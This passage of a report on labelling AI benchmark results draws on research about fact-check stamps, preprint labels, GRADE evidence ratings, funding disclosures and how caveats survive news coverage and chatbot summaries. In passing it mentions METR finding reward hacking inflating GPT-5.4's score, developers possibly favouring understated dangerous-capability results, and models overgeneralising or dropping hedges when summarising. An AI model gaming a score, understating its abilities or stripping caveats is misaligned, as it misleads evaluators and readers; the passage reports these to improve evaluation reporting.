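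One difference between news and AI leaderboards could reverse the effect on unlabelled items. Fact-checkers mostly flag failures, but ARC Prize's badge marks results that have passed a check. If a site awards badges and never announces failed checks, a missing badge could mean that nobody checked the score or that it failed. For a reader who thinks a score has a probability p of being sound and a chance c of having been checked,

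P(sound | no badge) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

With p at 90% and c at 80%, the probability falls to 64%. With c at 2%, it stays at almost 90%. Readers who overestimate how many models get tested would therefore judge untested models too harshly, including those from companies too small to qualify.

Pennycook and colleagues had no group that saw only "TRUE" stamps, so their work doesn't measure this effect. But participants who saw both stamps shared unstamped headlines less than the control group did, even though they had read that unstamped meant unchecked. The researchers suggest that people also worry about their reputation when sharing. A journalist choosing between a badged score and an unbadged one might have the same worry.

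### Whether readers understand that nobody has checked

An unverified AI result is similar to a preprint, a scientific paper made public before peer review, in which other researchers assess it for a journal. Authors and journalists often label preprints, but many readers don't know what the label means.

Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024), in *Public understanding of preprints*, collected 1,702 definitions of "preprint" from Americans who had just read a news story about one. Only 18.7% of the usable answers were technically accurate, meaning they mentioned at least one of three features: the paper has had no peer review, has not appeared in a journal, or is publicly available. The figure was 27.8% among students and 9.7% in the general population. Many people guessed the meaning from the parts of the word, and some seemed to have misread it as "reprint".

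Some took "preprint" to mean the opposite of what it does. One student wrote that it meant researchers had reviewed the article, which made it more trustworthy. Fleerackers and colleagues quote such answers but did not count them. *Preprints in times of COVID19* argues that the word encourages this mistake because it suggests a paper good enough to print, and recommends a plainer term such as "unrefereed manuscript". An AI label such as "preliminary score" could similarly mislead readers by implying that a final, checked score will follow.

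About half the participants read a version of the story that identified the study as a preprint and explained the term. Students who read this version defined "preprint" more accurately, but participants from the general population did not. In the University of Georgia's *What is a preprint?*, Fleerackers says that even with a brief definition, the label "doesn't seem to move the needle". The researchers advise journalists to explain peer review briefly and to warn that the findings may change.

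Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (*Caution, Preprint!*, 2022) asked about credibility instead of definitions and got more encouraging results. In most of their experiments, people rated the credibility of five real findings from psychology and economics on a scale from 1 to 7. Some were told that the findings came from peer-reviewed articles, and others that they came from preprints. The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' ratings in standard deviations.

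| Participants | What readers of the preprint version saw | Peer-reviewed | Preprint | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204, Germany | The word "preprint" | 4.24 | 4.09 | 0.18 |
| 466, US | The word "preprint" | 4.73 | 4.58 | 0.14 |
| 113, Germany | A long explanation | 4.15 | 3.67 | 0.70 |
| 727, US | "Not peer reviewed" | 4.65 | 4.42 | 0.21 |
| 727, US | A short explanation from the authors | 4.65 | 4.39 | 0.25 |
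| 727, US | A short explanation with no named source | 4.65 | 4.31 | 0.33 |

The last three rows come from one experiment with 727 participants divided among four groups. Readers of the short explanation learned that independent researchers normally assess a paper's quality and that this paper had not (yet) gone through that standard procedure.

The word "preprint" may slightly lower credibility even without an explanation, although Wingen and colleagues conclude that readers don't distinguish preprints from reviewed papers until someone explains the difference. Neither of the experiments that used the word alone found a significant difference, but both differences were in the same direction. Weighting the two by their precision gives a combined effect of about 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.30. In the last experiment, the plain statement "not peer reviewed" lowered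 credibility nearly as much as the full explanation, and the three preprint groups did not differ significantly.

The explanation did change people's reasons. Those who read it rated the preprints' quality control at 3.7 to 3.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 among those who saw only the plain statement. A longer notice may therefore help readers understand what is missing, even if it hardly changes how much they trust the result.

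The two US experiments also excluded anyone who twice failed questions about the text. In the second, about 30% of recruits failed, and participants who saw an explanation had to answer three extra questions. The US results describe readers who paid attention and understood the text, so ordinary leaderboard readers would probably react less. This screening may also be why the short explanation had an effect, while the one that Fleerackers and colleagues tested had none in the general population.

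An AI notice also can't fully copy the short explanation, which seemed to work partly by telling people that the researchers had not yet followed their field's standard procedure. AI has no such procedure. A notice can truthfully state that nobody outside the company has repeated a test, but it can't imply that most other results have passed such a check.

### What researchers want to see

Soderberg, Errington and Nosek (2020), in *Credibility of preprints*, asked 3,759 researchers how important 19 kinds of information would be for judging a preprint. A majority rated eight of them very or extremely important. One was the authors' conflicts of interest, and the other seven concerned openness, such as links to the data, or independent verification, such as whether another group could reproduce the results. Most respondents gave little weight to anonymous comments and simple endorsements. Differences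 between disciplines were small.

The researchers examined eight preprint services in 2019 and found almost none of this information on display. Usage figures, such as download counts, were the only item that most services showed. These are easy to collect, while verification takes time, money and agreement on what counts as a check. AI leaderboards face the same problem, and usage figures are a poor substitute for a second measurement.

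In the survey, Soderberg and colleagues asked researchers what they value but did not observe how they choose papers. They recruited volunteers through mailing lists, social media and similar channels, and nearly 70% of respondents were favourable to preprints. Less favourable respondents gave somewhat more weight to authors' details and peer review. Still, the answers match what technical evaluators told Reuel and colleagues, which is that they want to know whether someone else can reproduce an AI score.

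### Designing the label

The experiments support giving every result a status. If a site labels only the failures, readers trust the unlabelled results too much, and if it labels only the successes, they may trust the rest too little. Three short statuses would cover most cases: "outside test agrees", "outside test differs" and "no outside test". The same applies to a developer's launch announcement, where one score with a badge may appear in a table with twenty others. A column headed "Measured by" would show readers which scores came from the company itself.

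A site could instead put a single sentence above the table, such as "Developers measured these scores unless marked". This takes less space, but some readers will miss it or misread it. Pennycook and colleagues told participants in advance that unstamped headlines were unchecked, and 16% still said those headlines had been checked and verified. When Wintle and colleagues put the meaning of probability words behind a link, fewer than half of readers ever opened it.

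"Unverified" and "disputed" need separate labels because nobody has checked an unverified score, whereas somebody has checked a disputed one and disagrees with it. Suppose a site lists 100 scores. Outsiders have disputed 10 of them, of which 4 are sound, and nobody has checked the other 90, of which 85 are sound. With separate labels, a reader who knew these rates would give a disputed score a 40% chance of being sound and an unchecked one about 94%. With one label for both, the reader could only give every score 89%, which is far too high for the disputed ones. People also tend to assume that "unknown" means "bad", as Samet's captains did when they expected poor information from sources that nobody had rated.

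A "verified" mark should say what was checked. CAIS re-ran OpenAI's test of GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, for which OpenAI had reported 57.7%. A tick alone beside that score would have suggested that the benchmark was sound, though many of its tasks were broken. A better label would be "CAIS re-ran this test in OpenAI's harness and got 54.7%. It did not check the tasks." Including the second score also lets readers decide whether a 3-point difference matters.

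The label should give the date of the check and the version of the model and benchmark, because the facts behind a mark can change after the check. Hidden tasks leak, companies update their models, and Epoch AI had to correct much of FrontierMath after publishing scores on it. ARC Prize can remove a result from its leaderboard if it finds a violation, but the badge may still appear in old screenshots and slides. If the badge included a date, readers could at least look for a newer result.

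Dates also help with new results, which usually attract the most attention before anyone has checked them. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email indicating that Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers disputed it. During that time, the tags on other stories could make the untagged one look accurate. ARC Prize may publish its score up to 30 days after a model's release, by which time many people will have read the company's announcement. A notice such as "No outside test as of 3 October" would show readers that a check might still come. None of the experiments described here tested the effect of a date.

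If 98 out of 100 scores are marked "no outside test", the notice doesn't help readers choose between those scores, and regular visitors, who have little reason to reread it, may stop noticing it. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* reports that bioRxiv, medRxiv and other preprint servers display a similar standing disclaimer that their papers have not been "certified" by peer review.

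The experiments above could not detect that kind of fatigue. Pennycook and colleagues' participants saw at most 32 headlines in one sitting, and Wingen and colleagues' rated five findings. The trial of NewsGuard's shields lasted for weeks, but most participants rarely visited an unreliable site, so it can't show whether they had stopped noticing the shields. A leaderboard could measure fatigue by showing the notice to a random half of new visitors and asking both halves who had measured a particular score, on the first visit and again a month later. If the difference between the halves had shrunk by the second visit, the notice would have lost some of its effect.

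## Ratings of evidence quality and statements of who paid

The label "outside test agrees" shows that someone has checked a score, but not how strong the evidence is for the conclusions people draw from it. Medical reviewers face a similar problem when studies of one treatment vary in quality. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the evidence on a question as high, moderate, low or very low.

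### How GRADE reaches a rating

A reviewer rates the evidence for one outcome at a time, so the evidence that a drug relieves pain may be rated high while the evidence on its rare side effects is rated low. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, because random assignment tends to make the treated and untreated groups alike in everything except the treatment. Evidence from observational studies, in which patients or their doctors chose the treatment, normally starts with a low rating.

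The reviewer then looks for reasons to lower the rating. *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* (Büchter, Betsch and colleagues, 2020) lists risk of bias, unexplained inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision, and other threats such as publication bias or vested interests. A reviewer can also raise the rating, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

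Suppose three randomised trials find that a drug eases tinnitus, but the trials were small and all the patients worked in noisy factories. The evidence starts at high, loses a level for imprecision and another for indirectness, and ends at low. A low rating means that the true effect may differ substantially from the trials' estimate, not that the drug fails.

### Which parts suit an AI evaluation

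| Reason to lower the rating | Medical example | Counterpart in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Patients knew which treatment they had | The model had seen the questions, or the scorer accepted wrong answers |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree and nobody knows why | Two testers get different scores from what seems the same set-up |
| Indirectness | The trial's patients differ from the drug's users | The tester had an earlier version, or a quiz stood in for laboratory work |
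| Imprecision | Few patients | Few questions |
| Publication bias | The company held back unfavourable trials | The developer published only its best result |

Indirectness, imprecision and selective publication apply to AI evaluations almost unchanged. Indirectness may be the most useful, because a rater has to name the claim before judging how directly the test bears on it. The fictional developer's 80% score is direct evidence of how the model performs on the benchmark, but indirect evidence that it can do a scientist's job.

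Inconsistency is harder to judge because it takes at least two results, and Reuel and colleagues found that nearly all pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one source. A rater who sees no disagreement may have only one result. The risk of bias matters as much in AI as in medicine, but the medical checks on randomisation and patient dropout don't help to find contamination or a faulty answer key.

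GRADE's starting grade doesn't apply to AI benchmark scores, because it reflects how well a study can show that a treatment caused a difference, and a benchmark score measures one model's performance, not the effect of a treatment. However, reviewers could rate a randomised trial that compares people working with and without an AI system much as they would a drug trial.

Medicine's reasons for raising an evidence rating apply unevenly to AI evaluations. A very large effect can raise a rating in medicine because it is hard to explain by differences between patients, but a surprisingly high AI score can result from a fault such as reward hacking, as METR found with GPT-5.4. The rule that raises a rating when biases would have hidden an effect works well for AI. If evaluators found a dangerous ability even though they had only four days and the model refused some requests, those weaknesses make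 the finding more convincing. The same weaknesses would make a failure to find the ability less convincing, so raters should grade the conclusion rather than the test.

### Telling people that evidence is weak

A rating helps only if readers respond to it. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they do, in two randomised experiments on American adults. Participants saw an infographic, adapted from one in the medical journal *The Lancet*, showing that eye protection cut the chance of catching or passing on Covid-19 from 16% to 5.5%. The original infographic described the certainty of this evidence as low.

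In the first experiment, 949 people saw the infographic with the "quality" or "certainty" of the evidence rated either "high" or "low". They then rated the information and their own intentions on scales from 1 to 7. Those who saw "low" trusted the information less (4.11 against 4.74), thought eye protection less effective (4.16 against 4.64) and were less inclined to wear it (3.47 against 3.85). The differences were 0.39, 0.27 and 0.18 standard deviations. The choice between "quality" and "certainty" made no difference to these answers, though people found "quality" slightly easier to understand.

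The second experiment had 1,191 participants and added a group that saw no rating.

| Average answer, from 1 to 7 | "Low" | No rating | "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Perceived effectiveness | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Intention to wear eye protection | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

The "low" rating reduced trust by 0.25 standard deviations and perceived effectiveness by 0.19, compared with no rating. The "high" rating had no statistically significant effect, and none of the differences in intention was significant. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people who see no rating respond as if the evidence were of high quality.

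On trust and effectiveness, the group without a rating averaged about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high". The 95% confidence interval for the effect of "high" on trust runs from about zero to 0.42 points, so the label may have a real effect that the experiment was too small to establish. The researchers suggest another explanation, that people assume the evidence is middling and react more strongly to bad news than to good. Under either explanation, readers are more trusting when weak evidence has no rating than when it is rated honestly.

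People may have good reason to judge a measure less effective when the evidence for it is weak. Someone who expected little from eye protection, for example, can reasonably stay closer to that expectation when the new evidence is poor. But people may also confuse weak evidence with a weak effect, even though the true effect could be larger than the estimate as well as smaller. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Readers could make a similar mistake with the AI Assurance Levels if they took a high level, which describes how deeply auditors looked, as praise for the company.

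The material was health advice from a single infographic, and the rating came without reasons. Readers of AI evaluations would often see ratings from several companies together. If only some companies rated their evidence, one that rated its own "low" would probably lose trust to a rival that gave no rating, even if the rival's evidence was worse. A leaderboard could avoid this by rating every result on the same terms.

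### Telling people why it is weak

A publisher could describe the weakness of the evidence instead of grading it. Büchter and colleagues tested this approach in Germany with eight versions of a text about Oroxil, an invented drug for tinnitus. The 1,633 people in the final sample imagined that they had tinnitus and that several treatments had failed. All the versions gave the same figures for the drug's effect. The table combines the participants who thought Oroxil had a proven benefit with those who thought it might help.

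| What the text said about the evidence | Proven or possible benefit (%) |
|---|---|
| Studies "show" that Oroxil can reduce tinnitus | 66.7 |
| Studies "indicate" that it may | 61.9 |
| "Indicate", and more research is needed | 63.2 |
| "Indicate", and the company has not published all its studies | 62.6 |
| "Indicate", and the participants had worked in loud noise | 62.6 |
| "Indicate", and the studies were small | 60.2 |
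| Small studies and unpublished ones | 65.0 |
| Small studies, unpublished ones and noisy workplaces | 53.3 |

Changing "show" to "indicate" did not significantly affect how effective readers thought the drug was, and neither did the type of weakness described. The researchers had expected mention of unpublished studies to lower the ratings most, but readers who learned of them answered almost exactly like those who read only that more research was needed. Readers told of three weaknesses rated the drug less effective than those told of two (p = 0.04), but not significantly less effective than those told of one, so Büchter and colleagues treat that result with caution. People's intention to take the drug also did not differ significantly between the versions.

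The largest gap, between the unqualified text and the one with three weaknesses, is 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 23). The trial's protocol, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues' *Communicating Uncertainty From Limitations in Quality of Evidence to the Public* (2019), classed comparisons of this kind as exploratory, and picking the two most extreme of eight groups exaggerates the gap. Still, the result suggests that listing several weaknesses may influence some readers whom a single weakness would not.

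Several differences may explain why a one-word rating worked in the American experiments while a sentence did little in the German one. The word "low" gives readers a judgment, but readers who learn that a study was small have to work out for themselves why that matters. The German text put its caveats after the drug's results, and Büchter and colleagues suspect that an earlier warning would have more effect. They also think that the figures distracted people, who may not distinguish the size of an effect from the quality of the evidence for it. Five answer options may also have been too few to detect small changes in belief.

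For an AI result, then, a sentence such as "the developer did not publish all its runs" may not help readers much on its own. A clearer version would give the consequence first: "This score may be too high, because the developer published only the best of its runs."

### Whether the wording of the rating matters

Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, compared GRADE's standard phrases with plainer ones. They analysed answers from 543 people in the US and 452 in Norway, who read about a real trial that tested whether wearing glasses prevents Covid-19. Different versions of the text described the overall uncertainty in GRADE's language, in plain language or not at all, and half of them also gave a margin of error.

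The researchers counted "mixed but more unsure than sure" as the correct reading of the evidence. Among people who saw no margin of error, these percentages chose it:

| Description of the uncertainty | US (%) | Norway (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 42 |
| GRADE's language | 33 | 42 |
| Plain language | 37 | 53 |

Across both countries, plain language multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.82 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.88). The evidence that GRADE's language helped was inconclusive, but the two wordings were only 4 points apart in the US, so the trial doesn't establish that plain language is better than GRADE's. Even with plain language, about half the Norwegians and most of the Americans answered incorrectly. Some of their wrong answers were too cautious rather than too trusting.

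Fewer people answered correctly when a margin of error was added to the plain description, because more of them decided that the evidence was "very unsure". Of those shown the margin, 73% failed to choose the statement that matched it, that glasses might reduce the risk a little but might also increase it a little. Van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range reduces trust in a publisher only slightly, but readers may not learn much from the range unless the text explains it.

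The descriptions did affect what people said they would do. In Norway, three of the four versions that described the overall uncertainty reduced the share of people who said they would probably wear or recommend glasses during a surge of infections, by 14 to 19 percentage points. In the US, the two versions that combined such a description with a margin of error reduced it by about 21 points. The US results are less reliable because the researchers excluded a quarter of the participants after random assignment, mostly for reasons such as failed attention checks.

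### Doctors and industry money

Publishers often say who paid for a study and leave readers to decide what that means for its quality. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) examined how doctors use this information. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, the researchers wrote summaries of trials of three invented drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina, and gave each trial high, medium or low methodological rigour. Each summary named the US National Institutes of Health (a public body), a large drug company or no funder. Each of 269 American doctors read three summaries that differed in both rigour and funding.

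The doctors had more confidence in the rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. But at the same level of rigour, they had less confidence in company-funded trials and were less willing to act on them. According to NEJM Clinician, they had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials, and the industry version also disclosed the lead author's financial ties to the company. The experiment therefore can't show how much the funding alone affected the doctors' judgement.

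The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard, reported that the discount applied even to large, well-designed trials. This worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's rigour should count for more than its funder.

Two later trials found no clear drop in readers' confidence when funding was disclosed. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts of randomized controlled trials*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each, drawn from 75 real industry-funded trials. Naming the funder changed confidence by +0.2 on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 1.0). Naming both the funder and the authors' financial interests changed it by −0.4 (−1.3 to 0.4). The researchers designed the trial to detect only large effects, so it could have missed a moderate drop.

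In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation of clinical trial results*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) surveyed 395 Dutch psychiatrists about an invented antipsychotic drug. The psychiatrists rated the credibility of a trial summary at an average of 4.64 out of 10 with industry funding and 4.76 without, and the confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about half a point. The trial's result mattered more, with an average rating of 5.10 when the new drug did no better than an existing one and 4.29 when it did better. The psychiatrists also agreed strongly, at 8.0 out of 10, that a drug company can influence a study's results, but they didn't apply this belief to the summary they read.

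One likely reason for the conflicting results is that the American doctors saw summaries with different funders side by side, which makes the funder harder to overlook, while the French and Dutch doctors each read only one summary. The studies also differed in country, specialty and material, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the label "measured by the developer" would have more effect in a leaderboard column, next to scores from outside testers, than in a company's own announcement.

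### How much to discount a developer's score

Evidence supports some suspicion of industry-funded studies. UCSF's *Industry funding changes study results research shows* (2012) summarises a review of drug and device studies that found 24% more favourable results in industry-sponsored studies than in others. The sponsored studies' conclusions were also more likely to be inconsistent with their results.

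That figure doesn't show how much readers should discount companies' results, or even whether they should trust them less or more than independent ones. Suppose independent researchers test 100 drugs, of which 50 work, and get favourable results for 90% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. They report 50 favourable results, of which 90% are right. Companies also test 100 drugs and report 62 favourable results, which is 24% more. If 50 of the companies' drugs work and all 12 extra results are false, only 45 of the 62, or 73%, are right. But if 65 of their drugs work and their tests are as accurate as the independent ones, they also get 62 favourable results, and 94% of those are right.

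The same uncertainty applies to AI developers, whose reported scores may be high because the developers favour their own models or because they know how to get the best performance from them. On GPQA Diamond, developers' scores differ from Epoch AI's by about one point on average, which would justify only a small deduction. Outsiders have checked too few private and agentic tests to set a deduction for those.

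A developer may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities. If such a score understates the danger, readers who lower every score labelled "measured by the developer" will make the danger look even smaller. On these tests, the label should lead readers to ask whether the developer tried hard enough to draw out the ability.

The Incidental Economist argues that the American doctors may have been rational, because a summary doesn't reveal whether a company withheld data, suppressed unfavourable trials or used a ghostwriter. On this view, the right discount depends on how much remains hidden. If a developer publishes its plan, every run and the full transcripts, readers can judge most of the work directly and have less to suspect. Readers who deduct points for a weak method they can see, and then deduct more because a company used it, may count the same fault twice.

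Kesselheim and colleagues recommended similar remedies for drug trials, including open protocols and data, an end to selective reporting, and independent review of the outcomes. A label on an AI result could show who ran the test and whether they took such steps, as in "Measured by the developer, all runs published" or "Measured by the developer, method not described". If both results were labelled only "Measured by the developer", readers might discount them equally, and the more careful company would gain little from its work.

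## Whether caveats survive news reports and AI summaries

A label such as "Measured by the developer, all runs published" helps only the people who see it. Most people learn about an evaluation from a news story, a colleague or a chatbot's summary, any of which can omit the label or change its meaning.

### One caveat from test to headline

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release publicly because attackers could misuse it. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

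AISI qualified this result in two places. In the sentence giving its conclusion, it described the systems Mythos could attack as "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" and added that someone had to get the model into the network first. It explained separately that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not "say for sure" whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system.

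The first news stories included both qualifications. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quoted them at length. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* included the first qualification in its headline and the second in the key points above the story.

Other writers kept the caveat but turned what AISI had said it did not know into a reassuring finding. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* (2026) quoted the caveat accurately, but its opening said AISI had found that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". AISI had not tested a hardened network. *That Mythos moment what really happened and why it matters*, an explainer by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, used the missing defences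 as a reason to credit AISI with having "debunked extreme fears".

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. This time the headlines included no caveat like "weakly defended". The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* mentions that AISI was building harder tests with active defences, so a careful reader could infer that the existing tests had none. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) opened with the scores rather than the lack of defenders. TokenFeed, a news digest, had the most exaggerated headline, *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design*, although the model had failed 4 of 10 attempts at one simulation and 7 of 10 at the other.

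The caveat therefore dropped out of the headlines between the first test and the second, although both used the same simulation. AISI may have given it less prominence in May, making journalists less likely to repeat it. Follow-up stories also tend to focus on what has changed, and the simulation still had no defenders.

The number of attempts survived better. All six news accounts, including TokenFeed's, gave at least one result as a number of successes out of ten. Readers could therefore see that the model often failed, and could check whether the newer version was better at the first simulation. The rise from 3 to 6 successes has a p-value of 0.37 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, so chance could easily explain it.

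### How often science news keeps a caveat

*Reporting preprints in the media during the COVID-19 pandemic* found 80 South African online news stories that covered 114 preprints. For 59% of the preprints, the story gave no sign that the findings were provisional, and often just called the paper "a study". For another 24%, it used "preprint" or "not peer reviewed" without explaining what this meant. It gave a hint, such as "preliminary findings", for 11%, and a clear warning for only 5%.

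Journalists elsewhere may have done better. Fleerackers and colleagues write in their review of earlier research that much of the early coverage of Covid-19 preprints identified them as preprints. But few readers know what "preprint" means, so they may learn little from a story that uses the word without explaining it.

One journalist interviewed for *Science in motion* described asking whether readers needed a story now or could wait six to eight weeks for peer review. A journalist covering an AI launch usually has no such date to wait for, because there may never be a second test.

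Whether a caveat reaches the news depends heavily on the press release. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) analysed 996 press releases from journals and universities and 1,250 news stories. Many covered correlational studies, which find a link between two things without showing that one causes the other. When the press release included a caveat about this, 46% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when it did not. Only 14% of the press releases about correlational studies included such a caveat.

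Sumner and colleagues found no sign that caveats reduce a press release's news coverage, though fear of losing coverage may lead press officers to leave them out. Press releases with a caveat about cause and effect led to news stories 63% of the time, compared with 47% for those without. For caveats about health advice, the figures were 48% with and 56% without, a difference that chance could explain. The team's earlier study, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, found no evidence that exaggeration attracts more coverage.

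These studies only observed what press offices and journalists did, and press releases with caveats may differ from those without in other ways. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, therefore ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine UK press offices. They suggested edits to the releases that matched the headline and main claim to the evidence, added a separate statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, or did both. A control group got only a trivial change of wording. For most releases, matching the evidence meant using phrases such as "may increase" or "is linked to".

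Press offices could refuse the suggestions, and many drafts were already cautious, so the groups ended up with similar press releases. The researchers therefore also compared stories by what the final press release contained, regardless of its group.

| Share of news stories (%) | Suggestion made | No suggestion | Feature in press release | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline matches the evidence | 56 | 52 | 60 | 32 |
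| Main claim matches the evidence | 62 | 60 | 67 | 39 |
| Statement about cause and effect | 15 | 10 | 20 | under 1 |

Only the randomised comparison for headlines was statistically significant. The larger differences on the right are not based on the random assignment, so they have the same weakness as the earlier observational work. Neither suggestion significantly reduced the share of press releases that made the news. Adams and colleagues also cite parallel research by Bott and colleagues, in which caveats made researchers seem less confident to readers but did not make the stories less interesting.

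The finding that journalists rarely add caveats missing from the press release probably applies to AI too, since few reporters can re-run a benchmark. However, an AI company's launch announcement has a stronger commercial purpose than most university press releases, and technology reporters may treat caveats differently from health reporters.

### What language models leave out

Asking a chatbot to summarise a paper or system card adds another retelling. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles and collected 4,900 summaries. They counted a conclusion as broad if it applied the result to a whole category of people or things without saying how many, stated the result in the present tense, or turned it into a recommendation.

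Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts in the set already had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the newer models' summaries had one.

| Model | Simple request (%) | Told to avoid inaccuracies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for most models, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Across the tests, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may reward confident, widely applicable answers over cautious ones.

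They also report that the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, while ChatGPT-4.5's did. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet (p = 0.064) and ChatGPT-4.5 (p = 0.047) differed by only one summary, so these results are little basis for preferring one over the other.

For the full articles, the researchers compared three of the models with summaries that experts had written for doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. The models' odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as nearly five times as likely, which overstates it, because odds and probabilities are different. If 20% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, the odds would be 0.25, and the models' share would be

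(0.25 × 4.85) / (1 + 0.25 × 4.85) ≈ 55%

or less than three times as high. Journalists writing for the public may also generalise more than these experts did.

Changing "the model scored 80% on this test" to "the model answers 80% of science questions correctly" in a summary relies on the test being valid, which readers often need to question. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a broad conclusion isn't always wrong.

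Newer models have replaced all of these, but three models from 2025 showed a related problem. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, asked gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to summarise 1,200 clinical documents for doctors and rewrite them for patients. When the models mentioned a finding, they kept its original level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. They turned about two in five findings into definite statements, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". The versions for patients lost more of the uncertainty than the summaries for doctors did.

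These figures are rough. About a third of the phrases Du and colleagues tracked were plain negations, such as "no evidence of", rather than expressions of doubt. A program extracted the phrases, and human reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct.

It helped to tell the models more specifically to stick to the source and not turn hedged statements into definite claims. With that instruction, they kept the original certainty 43% to 63% of the time. The instruction that backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's study only told models not to introduce inaccuracies. The two studies used different models and texts, so they don't prove that the wording made the difference, but anyone who wants a summary of an AI evaluation could reasonably ask explicitly for its caveats.

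Two other studies suggest where such errors begin. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study covered one model and a small set of journals. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that two leading models interpreted general statements, such as "the treatment reduces pain", differently from laypeople and scientists. It warns that models may read more into such statements than their authors intended. An evaluator can reduce both risks by stating the main limitation in the abstract and naming the exact model and test in the conclusion.

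### "Could not be independently verified"

Journalists often write that a claim "could not be independently verified". For an AI score, this could mean that the company refused the reporter's request for access, that outside experts tried to repeat the test and failed, or that nobody tried before the deadline. Readers may have some reason to doubt the score if the company refused, and more if the experts failed, but they learn nothing about the score if nobody tried.

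The phrase "could not be independently verified" can also mislead when the benchmark is public and customers already have access to the model. An outsider could have re-run the test, so "has not been independently verified" would be more accurate. A reporter can avoid the ambiguity by giving the reason, as in "The company declined to let outsiders run the test" or "We found no outside test as of Tuesday."

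### Where to put the qualification

A writer can drop a footnote or a separate sentence without changing anything else, and a coloured tag disappears when someone copies the text. But a writer who removes "in 3 of 10 attempts" from a sentence has to edit the claim itself. This suggests that a qualification is more likely to survive if it is part of the claim's sentence or number, as the number of attempts did in the coverage of Mythos.

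Adams and colleagues' trial seems to support this. When the press release's headline matched the evidence, 60% of news headlines did too, but when the press release included a statement about cause and effect, only 20% of news stories included one. However, 32% of news headlines matched the evidence even when the press release's headline did not, and almost no story added a statement of its own. The differences are therefore 28 percentage points for headlines and about 20 for statements, which are much closer than 60% and 20%. The two features also conveyed different information, and the trial did not compare the same caveat in different positions, so the advantage of putting it inside the sentence is an inference.

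The inference is still good enough to act on, because the change takes almost no effort. The fictional developer could announce "80% in our own test" instead of adding an asterisk to the 80%. AISI's result could become "took over a simulated network with no defenders in 3 of 10 attempts". A sentence has room for only one or two such phrases, so the publisher should include the limitations whose omission would mislead readers most and explain the others separately.

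A direct test using language models would cost little. Researchers could write four versions of one announcement, with the same caveat in the headline figure, the main sentence, a later paragraph or a footnote. They could then ask several models to summarise each version many times and count how often the caveat appears in the summaries. A trial with journalists would take longer, but Adams and colleagues have shown that press offices will take part.

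## Three published results, graded and labelled

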